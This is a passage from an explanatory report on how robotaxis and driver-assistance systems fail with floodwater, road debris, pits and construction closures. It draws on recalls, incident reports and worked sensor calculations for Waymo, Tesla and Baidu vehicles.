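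Late detection could have produced a similar result, because a car that brakes too late also enters the water at reduced speed. This seems less likely given Waymo's wording, since "proceeded" suggests that the car continued when it could have stopped. The report doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the water, its speed on entry or the depth. The car's logs should contain the distance and speed, any depth estimate, the path the planner chose and whether a remote worker advised the car.

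### Recall 26E026 and the interim remedy

The recall covered 3,791 automated driving systems, every fifth- and sixth-generation system Waymo had in vehicles capable of driving without a human. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify, and the recall itself did not take the cars off the road.

Published accounts give different dates for the filing. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gives 30 April. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the manufacturer's report date as 1 May, and the published report has a submission date of 6 May.

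Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall on 24 April. US rules give a manufacturer five working days to report such a decision, so the deadline was 1 May. Waymo's next recall, which concerned freeway construction zones, has the same gap between its two official dates. NHTSA lists the manufacturer's report date as 12 June, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) has a submission date of 17 June. The two dates therefore probably record different steps of one filing. Most likely, Waymo notified the regulator by 1 May and 6 May is the date of the published version. Neither NHTSA document on the flood recall mentions 30 April.

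Waymo had applied an interim remedy on 20 April, the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the cars' operational design domain (ODD), excluding more situations with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. These measures make a car less likely to encounter a flood but, as Waymo described them, did not change what the car would do if it encountered one.

### Atlanta in May

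On 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory. None of Waymo's weather safeguards had taken effect, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026). Waymo did have official warnings to act on in San Antonio. The company told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that weather service alerts are only one input to its monitoring, but did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a flood caused by something other than rain, such as a burst water main.

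Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of an empty car in water almost as high as its headlights. Waymo said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads* that the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which leaves unclear whether it stopped before entering the water. A local television station had a viewer's photograph of the car driving into the water and reported that it stalled there. A person drove it away about an hour later, after the water had gone down.

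Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was a passenger in another Waymo car that day. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took two and a half hours, and her car got stuck in water three times.

| Place | What Knudsen described | Possible failures |
|---|---|---|
| Church car park | The car tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it. | A miss, or a bad choice of stopping place |
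| Road near Morehouse College | The car entered the water at normal speed, jerked, and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes before driving out. | A miss, or a depth estimate that was too low |
| Under a bridge near Mechanicsville | The car took the right lane, which had more water, while other cars got through on the left. An agent had to reverse it. | A miss, or a wrong comparison of the two lanes |

The second stop is the best evidence of a miss. Unlike the San Antonio car, Knudsen's car apparently didn't slow down for the water. But a passenger might not notice a car slowing slightly, and the software may have detected the water and classified it as shallow.

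The third stop happened in the kind of place where water is hardest to sense. The car also seems to have made poor use of the traffic around it. Other cars were moving easily through the left lane, which was good evidence that it was passable, and a human driver would probably have followed them.

Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery, that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid", and that Knudsen's car eventually continued without a tow. It blamed the speed of the storm. None of this contradicts Knudsen's account. The lack of a warning explains why the cars were out in the storm, but not why they drove into water in front of them. Someone would need the logs to determine whether the software had reported that water.

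It is also unclear whether the interim remedy applied to the streets where the Atlanta cars got stuck. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, and the published accounts do not give these streets' speed limits.

Waymo suspended service that week in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Semafor counted six cities but didn't list them. CBS News adds that cars had struggled with flooded streets in all five cities it names, but a suspension alone isn't evidence of that. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in Dallas and Houston as a precaution because forecasters expected severe weather.

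### San Francisco in November

Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September. It had changed how quickly its alerts respond to heavy rain and had updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco had 2.31 inches (5.9 cm) of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reported that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. At least five still got stuck on flooded streets, by the mayor's count, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

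Some of these cars made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a car stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers and blocked one of the few lanes still open. Another passenger said that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. At Fell Street and Masonic Avenue, a car stopped in a flooded junction, and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

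This is what one would expect if Waymo had set its cars to stop at a lower probability of deep water. A lower threshold keeps more cars out of floods but also stops more cars at water they could have crossed. However, no published evidence links the San Francisco stops to the recall or to the newer software. At least one car was disabled in a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard, so the cars may still sometimes enter deep water.

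The following week, Waymo closed its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. It shut down at 4 a.m. on 23 November, citing forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Closing ahead of a storm prevents both kinds of error but leaves passengers without a service.

### Had Waymo issued a final remedy?

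There was no public sign of a final remedy for the flood recall by early December 2026. In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not described one and required an amended report. Waymo quickly filed an amended report for the construction-zone recall, on 2 July, describing software to help its cars recognise such zones better and slow down in them. No equivalent report for the flood recall seems to have appeared. On 23 November the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described the recall in terms of tighter weather limits and software safeguards that Waymo had said it was working on.

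The September update may contain all or part of the final remedy, but Waymo's public description of it is too general to tell. Better floodwater detection would help with misses like the one Knudsen may have experienced, but it would not fix the defect described in the recall report, which concerns how the car responds to water it has already detected. In a useful amended report, Waymo would explain how it had changed that response.

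### Do human drivers do better?

People also drive into floods, often with worse results. The US National Weather Service, citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous floodwater. Many of those drivers presumably saw the water and misjudged it, and the San Antonio car seems to have made a similar error.

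That figure can't show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than people at avoiding floods. A fair comparison needs the number of times each kind of driver came to a flooded road, which nobody publishes. Suppose Waymo's cars came to 200 flooded roads and entered 10, while human drivers came to 100,000 and entered 3,000. Humans would account for 300 times as many cars in the water, but Waymo's rate would be higher, at 5 per cent against 3 per cent.

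Miles driven are a poor substitute for the number of floods encountered. Waymo suspends service in some of the worst weather, when many people still have to drive home, so its cars may encounter fewer floods per mile than human drivers do.

The outcomes differ too. The Waymo car that ended up in Salado Creek was empty, so no one could have drowned in it. In less serious cases, a stalled robotaxi often makes the news, while a person who stalls in a flooded street and gets a tow may never appear in any statistics. On the morning of the San Francisco stoppages, firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater. Comparing that number with the five Waymo cars the mayor mentioned would mean comparing rescues with stranded vehicles, in fleets of very different sizes.

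A fixed camera at a road that floods often could provide a better comparison. Researchers could count how many human drivers and how many robotaxis reach the water at each depth, and how many of each drive in.

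## Why do cars miss debris, and brake for harmless objects?

Unlike still water, a strip of tyre in the lane stands above the road and scatters some laser light back towards the car, so lidar can detect it. But the strip is small, low and dark, so it produces very few measurements from far away. Software that brakes on so little evidence will also brake for shadows, steam and overhead signs, and most ways of preventing that make the software more likely to miss the tyre.

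### How many lidar points does a strip of tyre return?

Take a lidar with beams 0.35° apart horizontally and 0.7° apart vertically, and a strip of tyre whose near side is 0.6 m wide and 0.15 m high. If *w* and *h* are the strip's width and height, *D* is its distance, and *α* and *β* are the two beam spacings in radians, the average number of points per sweep is

*N* = *wh* / (*D*² *αβ*)

At 100 m, neighbouring beams are 0.61 m apart horizontally and 1.22 m apart vertically, or one beam for every 0.75 m². The strip covers 0.09 m², so it gets an average of 0.12 points per sweep, and about seven sweeps in eight miss it. The average rises to 0.5 points at 50 m and 2 at 25 m.

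The figure of 2 points is an average, and it makes the strip seem slightly easier to detect than it is. The rows of beams are 31 cm apart at 25 m, so a row crosses the strip in only about half of the sweeps. The strip gets about four points in those sweeps and none in the rest.

A car needs about 49 m to stop from 40 mph and 120 m from 65 mph, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s². To stop in time, it would have to decide to brake when this lidar was averaging only half a point per sweep on the object at 40 mph, and less than a tenth of a point at 65 mph.

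Lidars with finer spacing do much better. *MODISSA* (2021) describes a research vehicle that carried an older rotating lidar, the Velodyne HDL-64E, with a spacing of 0.18° by 0.4°. The last row of the table uses an assumed spacing of 0.1° in both directions to represent a newer long-range lidar.

| Beam spacing | Points at 120 m | Points at 50 m | Points at 25 m | Distance for 5 points | Highest speed for stopping in that distance |
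|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35° × 0.7° | 0.08 | 0.5 | 2 | 16 m | 21 mph |
| 0.18° × 0.4° | 0.28 | 1.6 | 7 | 29 m | 30 mph |
| 0.1° × 0.1° | 2.1 | 12 | 47 | 77 m | 51 mph |

The five-point standard comes from *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset recorded with roadside lidars, which counts a labelled object as valid only if at least five lidar points fall on it. This is a rule for labelling data, and a car might need fewer points or more. By this standard, the finest lidar in the table detects an object early enough for a car to stop from 40 mph but not from 65 mph, even if the car brakes at 5 m/s², which shortens its stopping distance from 65 mph to 99 m.

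These figures assume that every beam that hits the strip produces an echo. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which works out what a lidar can be guaranteed to detect, makes the same assumption, and also assumes that the obstacle stands at a right angle to the ground and that the road's slope does not change. Under those conditions, an obstacle only 17 cm wide is wide enough to detect at 75 m. A curled piece of black rubber may break the first two conditions, because it absorbs most of the laser light and has no upright face.

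The benefit of a finer lidar may also be smaller in practice. *Can you see me now?* (2024) simulated lidars with 32, 64 and 128 rows of beams and found that they detected obstacles about equally well at close range, but that the 32-row lidar's performance fell rapidly with distance. Using real data, *RESOLVE* found that higher resolution let software track large vehicles for about another 20 m but made little difference for small targets.

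Cameras have far more resolution. If an image 5,000 pixels wide covers 60 degrees, the strip is about 24 pixels wide and 6 pixels high at 120 m. But it is hard to tell what those pixels show. A dark patch on dark asphalt could be rubber, a shadow, a skid mark or a tar repair, and a single image does not measure its height. Debris also varies too much for any list of object types to cover. Methods for recognising unfamiliar objects have their own limits.

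### Why does radar software discard stationary objects?

Radar measures how fast an object is getting closer. A car moving at speed *v* approaches a stationary object at *v* cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the object and the direction of travel. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), a stationary object straight ahead gets closer at 29.1 m/s, and one 30 degrees to the side at 25.2 m/s. Software can therefore predict how fast a stationary object in any direction will get closer, and remove the echoes that match.

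*RaMOD* (2026) uses this method to make moving vehicles stand out from roadside structures. It also misses a small share of moving road users, mainly those ahead of the car that are travelling in the same direction but much more slowly. A strip of tyre or a broken-down lorry on the road fits the stationary pattern exactly.

Developers accept this loss because radar is poor at judging height. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, explain that a typical car radar covers only a narrow vertical angle, which makes it hard to tell whether a car can drive under an object. At a distance of 120 m, a sign gantry 5 m above the radar is only 2.4 degrees above the horizontal. In one driving dataset they cite, overhead structures caused two of the ten automatic emergency stops in which the driver had not intervened.

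An expert told Carrier Management, an insurance magazine, that if a car braked for every object its radar sensed ahead, the false alarms would be endless. The magazine also reports that more than 80 Nissan Rogue drivers complained of unintended emergency braking, and ten of them said the road ahead was clear.

Radar software may also discard weak echoes. *SAFERad* (2025) studies filters based on radar cross-section, a measure of how much energy an object reflects. Weak echoes are more likely to be noise, so removing them reduces false alarms, but a small piece of rubber or plastic can also produce a weak echo.

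Another way to avoid false alarms is to require two sensors to agree. Suppose a camera and a radar each detect 90 per cent of hazards, each raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of clear scenes, and make their errors independently. If the car brakes only when both report a hazard, false alarms fall to 0.01 per cent, but it detects only 81 per cent of hazards. If it brakes when either reports one, it detects 99 per cent, but false alarms rise to about 2 per cent.

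Tesla's emergency braking required such agreement in a 2018 crash in Culver City, California. A Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was following a vehicle that changed lanes and revealed a stationary fire truck. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the Tesla accelerated towards its set speed and detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before hitting the truck at 31 mph. Its emergency braking never activated. The investigators did not establish whether a stationary-object filter contributed, and the hardware is now old, but a fire truck is far larger than typical debris.

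### How many false alarms come with each real object?

Detection software usually gives each possible obstacle a score and reports it if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a car drives at 30 mph, processes ten frames a second, and encounters one real piece of debris every 10,000 miles. Those 10,000 miles take 333 hours, or 12 million frames. At a false-alarm rate of just one per million frames, the car raises 12 false alarms for each piece of debris. Even if it detects every piece, only one alarm in 13 is genuine.

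The ratio of false alarms to real objects depends heavily on how common debris is. If the car encountered a piece every 1,000 miles, the same software would raise only 1.2 false alarms for each real object. Rare hazards are harder to handle partly because nearly all frames contain no hazard, and any of those frames could trigger a false alarm.

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Suppose scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for clear road and 5 for nearby debris. A threshold of 4.75 gives one false alarm per million frames and detects the debris in 60 per cent of frames. Raising the threshold to 5.23 cuts false alarms to one for each real object, but detection falls to 41 per cent. For more distant debris, with an average score of 3, the same change cuts detection from 4 per cent of frames to about 1 per cent.

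### Does it help to wait for more frames?

The software can use a lower threshold if it tracks detections from frame to frame. With a threshold of 3.09, the software in this example raises a false alarm in one frame per thousand but detects the nearby debris in 97 per cent of frames. If the car brakes only after three consecutive detections in the same place, random false alarms fall to one per billion frames, or about 0.01 per 10,000 miles. The chance of detecting the debris three times in a row is still 92 per cent. Waiting for the two extra detections takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 2.7 m.

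That is a very good trade-off if the errors are random. But the lower threshold also produces 12,000 false detections per 10,000 miles. If just 1 per cent of them come from shadows or steam that look solid for three frames, they cause 40 false alarms, more than the original 12.

*Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017) describes an early urban test car that used a version of this approach. Its lidar software lowered the minimum size for distant obstacles, because they return few points, but accepted an obstacle only after detecting it enough times.

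Requiring consecutive detections works badly with a coarse lidar. At 40 mph, a car moves 1.8 m between frames. On a level road, with the lidar 2 m above the ground and the strip 50 m away, each row of beams moves about 7 cm up the strip from one frame to the next. With rows 0.7° apart, a row crosses the 15 cm strip for about two frames, then the lidar misses it for about six. Suspension movement makes the pattern less regular, but three hits in a row are unlikely.

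The software could instead require any three hits within ten frames. The strip would usually meet that condition in about a second, but by then the car would be 32 m away, too close to stop. Even if the brakes acted at once, the car would reach the strip at about 18 mph, though that is much better than 40 mph. The looser rule also admits about 36 times as many random false alarms, because the two earlier hits can fall in any two of the previous nine frames, which allows 36 combinations.

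### Poles, gates and chains

A car should sometimes drive over an object it has correctly detected. Braking hard for a plastic bag or a pile of leaves puts people in the cars behind at risk for no benefit, so the software also needs to estimate how much damage a collision would do. If that estimate is far too low, the car may hit a solid object even if its sensors detect it clearly.

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over. It was moving at 8 mph, according to the crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. Waymo told NHTSA in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that such a collision could occur if its perception system gave a pole a "low damage score". Waymo did not define the score, but it presumably represents the expected harm from hitting an object.

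Three other conditions had to hold for the car to hit the pole. The pole had to be within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. It had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. An ordinary kerb on the map would have prevented the collision, even with the wrong damage score.

The recall covered 672 vehicles. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges to its maps, and every affected car had both updates by 6 June. The map update protects cars from poles that Waymo knows about, while the software update could also help with new poles that aren't on the map yet.

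Waymo's next recall of this kind, in May 2025, covered 1,212 vehicles that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had identified seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object "or how the Waymo [automated driving system] responded to the detection". The filing does not divide the 16 collisions between those two causes, so they can't all be counted as misses.

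A car could plausibly miss a chain. A chain 4 m long and 2 cm thick has an area of 0.08 m², slightly less than the strip of tyre, and that area is spread across the whole lane. At 25 m, the coarse lidar in the earlier example would get about two points from it. Most of the neighbouring beams would pass above or below the chain, and an occupancy grid would count them as evidence that the lane was free. A closed gate usually has much more surface to detect, so in at least some of those cases the car is more likely to have detected the gate and responded poorly.

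Waymo released a software remedy on 7 November 2024, and it reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo reported that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but did not give a rate. The last of the nine additional collisions was on 11 December, when some cars might still have had the old software.

These barriers were visible to people. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, among other problems. It said several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects". It closed the case in July 2025, citing both recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

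### Debris and plastic posts

A car can detect debris and still hit it. In October 2024, a panel fell off a recreational vehicle in front of a Waymo car in Los Angeles County, and the car hit the panel at 15 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut. Under the assumptions above, a car needs about 9 m to stop from that speed. If the panel landed closer than that, the car might have hit it even with perfect detection.

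That December, another Waymo car hit debris at 15 mph in Culver City. The debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on, according to the report copied by Platform Aeronaut. Beam spacing probably doesn't explain this collision, because even the coarse lidar would get about 15 points from a strip of tyre 9 m away. Another vehicle may have hidden the debris until the car was close, or the software may have classified it as harmless. The published report does not include the sensor data needed to tell which happened.

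In 2025 two Tesla enthusiasts set out to cross the United States using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance system. About 60 miles into the trip, their Model Y hit a metal ramp lying on the motorway. The system neither braked nor swerved, according to *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025). The impact broke part of the suspension and may have worsened an existing battery fault, which accounted for most of the $22,000 repair estimate.

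The car was travelling at 76 mph and the ramp was visible for about eight seconds, according to Carscoops. In that time the car covered roughly 270 m, more than the 160 m or so it needed to stop. The passenger spotted the debris well in advance, but the driver took hold of the wheel only at the last second, according to Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025). So the human supervision failed as well. The software did not respond, which suggests that it missed the ramp, though it may have detected the ramp and classified it as safe to drive over.

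Some evidence suggests that this was not a one-off. Jalopnik reports that when the car reviewer Edmunds tested a 2026 Model Y, the car would not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes an owner who crossed the country, a trip of about 2,700 miles, without intervening once. But if debris in the lane turns up once every 10,000 miles, there is a 76 per cent chance of encountering none on such a trip, so one success is weak evidence of how the system handles it.

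In August 2026 a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Tesla robotaxi as it stopped at a row of flexible plastic posts, crept forward, reversed, crept forward again and then drove through them. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) argues that the car had detected the posts and made a bad decision. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* instead says the car failed to identify a fixed obstacle.

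The repeated stops make Electrek's explanation more likely, although the car could have been hesitating over the road layout. A remote operator might also have approved the manoeuvre. Electrek also says the car can't tell plastic from concrete, which would make the same decision much more dangerous elsewhere. But the video doesn't show that the car can't tell them apart. It might have pushed through because it had classified the posts as flexible.

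### Who gets hurt when a car brakes for nothing?

Sudden braking injures test drivers, among others. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving in test vehicles from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The count comes from Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) injury data that TechCrunch published in 2026. OSHA is the US workplace safety regulator.

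Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, TechCrunch found that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury and that phantom debris often caused the braking. The claim about debris may be too strong. In BGR's account, it comes from Zoox drivers, who said this happened sometimes. SlashGear reports that at least one injury followed braking for real children, when braking hard was presumably right.

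The figures cannot be used to calculate a rate of phantom braking, because OSHA's reporting rules leave out some injuries and the summaries do not give the miles driven. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies expanded their testing, so a higher count does not necessarily mean worse software. Some of the vehicles were also modified Toyota Highlanders used to test software before driverless use, not the robotaxis that carry the public.

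The danger to people behind is easier to calculate. Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are travelling at 30 mph, 1.5 seconds apart, and the robotaxi brakes at 8 m/s² for a shadow. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car behind hits the robotaxi at about 18 mph. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the car behind stops with more than 4 m to spare.

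A car can make false alarms less harmful by braking gently while it gathers more evidence, then braking hard only if the object still looks dangerous. This works best when the car detects the object early. If it gets its first reliable lidar points from the object at 25 m, a car traveling at 40 mph has no time to brake gently first.

Some needless braking is for real objects rather than false alarms. Engadget also cites research from the University of California, Irvine, which found that self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the side of the road. The car may have located the object correctly. A better sensor would not prevent such a stop, because the car's mistake is predicting that the object will affect its path.

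## Why do cars drive into pits, closed lanes and smoke?

Software that searches the lane for objects can work as designed and still send a car into a pit, a closed lane or smoke, because none of these is a solid object standing on the road, as a strip of tyre is. A pit lies below the road surface, a closed lane may have good asphalt, and a car can drive through smoke without hitting anything.

### How much of a pit can a sensor detect?

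Take a lidar 2 m above a level road and a pit that stretches 3 m along the lane. The lowest beam that clears the pit's near edge carries on downwards and hits the far wall slightly below the road surface. The near edge hides everything deeper. If *H* is the sensor's height, *w* the length of the pit and *D* the distance to its near edge, the visible strip of the far wall has a depth of

*s* = *Hw* / *D*

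From 49 m away, the distance a car needs to stop from 40 mph, a lidar 2 m above the road can see only the top 12 cm (2 × 3 / 49 m) of the far wall of a pit 3 m wide. If the pit is 3 m deep, the lidar can't see its floor until it is 2 m from the edge. By then, the front bumper of a car with a roof-mounted lidar is roughly at the edge.

| Distance to the near edge | Visible part of the far wall | Vertical angle of the opening | Rows of lidar beams in the opening |
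|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 5 cm | 0.02° | 0.1 |
| 49 m | 12 cm | 0.13° | 0.6 |
| 25 m | 24 cm | 0.49° | 2 |
| 10 m | 60 cm | 2.6° | 11 |

The last column assumes 128 rows of beams spread evenly over 30 degrees. At 49 m, the pit's 3 m opening takes up less of the lidar's vertical view than a strip of tyre 15 cm high. Doubling the distance halves the tyre's apparent height but cuts the pit's to about a quarter.

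Neighbouring rows hit the road about 5 m apart at that distance, so a pit can fall between two rows and leave the data the same as for an intact road. As the car moves forward, a row soon lands inside the pit, but it provides little evidence. A beam that would have hit the road at 50 m instead hits the pit's far wall at 52 m, 8 cm below road level. If the car's nose dips by 0.1 degrees, the apparent height of the road at 52 m changes by 9 cm, so the software could easily attribute the difference to the car's movement.

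Comparing beams within a row works better. If the pit is narrower than the road, the beams on either side return from 50 m and the middle beams from 52 m. The far wall also faces the lidar, so its echo could be more than 20 times as strong as the road's if both surfaces are equally reflective. A trench across the whole road removes the difference in distance within the row, and sloping sides of loose earth return a weaker echo.

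A drop-off has no far wall. If the ground beyond an edge 49 m away is 1 m lower, the lidar first reaches it almost 25 m past the edge, which leaves a long gap in the data. The top of an ordinary 5 per cent ramp at the same distance also produces a gap, because the ramp falls away more steeply than the beams do, and wet asphalt can produce one too. A car that braked for every gap would brake at the top of many hills. The stored map can help, since a gap is more suspicious where the map shows level road.

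A camera with 5,000 pixels across a 60-degree field of view has enough resolution to pick out the pit, since the opening appears about 11 pixels high at 49 m. But those pixels show the top of an earth wall, which may look like a shadow or a dark repair in the asphalt.

### The pit in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025 a driverless taxi from Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, fell into a 3 m deep construction pit in Chongqing's Yongchuan district. Bystanders lowered a wooden ladder for the only passenger, who was unharmed, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

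Witnesses said that barricades and warning signs surrounded the works, but it is unclear whether the car hit a barrier before it fell. If a barricade stood across the car's path, the car would have either missed it or wrongly decided that it could drive through or around it. The difficulty of detecting the pit would then hardly matter, because lidar can detect an upright object like a barricade from much farther away. If there was a gap in the barricades, the car may have treated the gap as the way forward and failed to detect the hole behind it.

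Baidu responded that its fleet had driven more than 100 million km without a "liability accident", but that figure does not help explain this accident. The company has remote drivers at its Yongchuan base who can take control when a car has a problem. The Standard does not report whether one of them was watching, and a remote driver can prevent a fall only if someone or something alerts them before the car reaches the edge.

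No one seems to have published a finding on the cause. The known facts fit a missing signal, a misreading or a bad decision, and investigators would need the sensor logs to tell which.

### What tells a car that a lane is closed?

The road surface in a closed lane is usually sound, and lidar can measure it correctly. Only cones, signs, flashing lights or people show that the car should stay out. A car that enters may therefore have measured the lane's shape accurately but misinterpreted these warnings.

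Suppose workers close a lane with a row of cones 25 m apart. An occupancy grid records each cone as a small obstacle with free space before and after it. To recognise the closure, the software has to join the cones into a line and work out which side is closed. If it joins only cones up to 30 m apart, one missing cone leaves a 50 m gap that looks like an entrance. If it joins cones up to 60 m apart, it will bridge that gap, but it may also connect stray cones on the shoulder and mark an open lane as closed.

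The stored map may add to the problem because it still shows the lane as open. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) lists this mismatch between map and road among the particular difficulties of roadworks, along with displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures. A car can request help from a remote worker, but that person might need ten seconds to understand the scene, and at 65 mph the car covers about 290 m in that time.

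Self-driving cars also can't rely on following other traffic to avoid closed lanes. In April 2024, a Waymo car returning to its San Francisco depot pulled over in a coned-off area on a ramp to Highway 101. Five more Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it into the closure, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first car had apparently detected that it could not continue, but it stopped in the wrong place. Its only other route was the freeway, where Waymo then required a human driver in its Bay Area cars, so a safety restriction helped strand it in the closure.

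### Ramp signs and cones in spring 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, and within six months its cars were entering construction zones. In Phoenix, one car did so on 11 April 2026 and five more did on 19 April. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". Road agencies design such signs to be conspicuous, so the cameras probably recorded them, and Waymo's statement is fairly direct evidence that the cars misread the signs.

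The Phoenix closures were also planned, so an up-to-date list of closures could have kept the cars off those ramps even if they could not read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures, but this did not prevent the next incident.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first would be a misreading, and the second a bad decision similar to the one in San Antonio, where a car detected floodwater and drove on. Waymo did not name the other hazards, but the software may have rated slowing down or stopping in fast traffic as more dangerous than passing between the cones.

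A passenger's account suggests that some cars did not detect the roadworks they were driving through. Elliot Slade, who was riding through San Francisco that month, told CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it through the zone. A car that had detected the roadworks would have had little reason to accelerate, unless it was avoiding something else.

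The incidents came in clusters, with five cars on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next one probably will too. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, although they can copy each other's, as they did at the ramp in 2024. As a partial remedy, the company can block a closed stretch of road for the rest of the fleet after one car enters it, provided someone notices quickly.

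The resulting recall in June covered 3,871 driving systems, which were all those capable of driverless freeway travel. New software addressed both of the causes Waymo had listed by improving the recognition of construction zones and raising their priority relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Slowing from 65 to 25 mph cuts the stopping distance from 120 m to about 21 m, which protects workers even if the car should not have entered the zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to assist a car inside a zone.

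Waymo began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could drive without a human had the new software.

### The closed lanes of autumn 2026

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. On 6 November, the company made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Wilkins calls the change a software update, while Infobae says it narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the cars are meant to drive. The quoted wording fits a narrower ODD better. If so, Waymo had tried to keep the cars away from closures but had not yet changed how they behaved at one.

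California banned Waymo cars from state freeways after two events in early November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

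The car on Interstate 280 almost certainly detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to go round them. Officers hold back traffic by driving slowly across the lanes, and the car may have mistaken this for slow traffic that it could overtake. It might instead have recognised the police operation and planned badly, but no published log shows which happened.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the department noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. Before the ban is lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction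 zones and emergency vehicles, among other situations. The company also suspended driverless freeway trips in other states.

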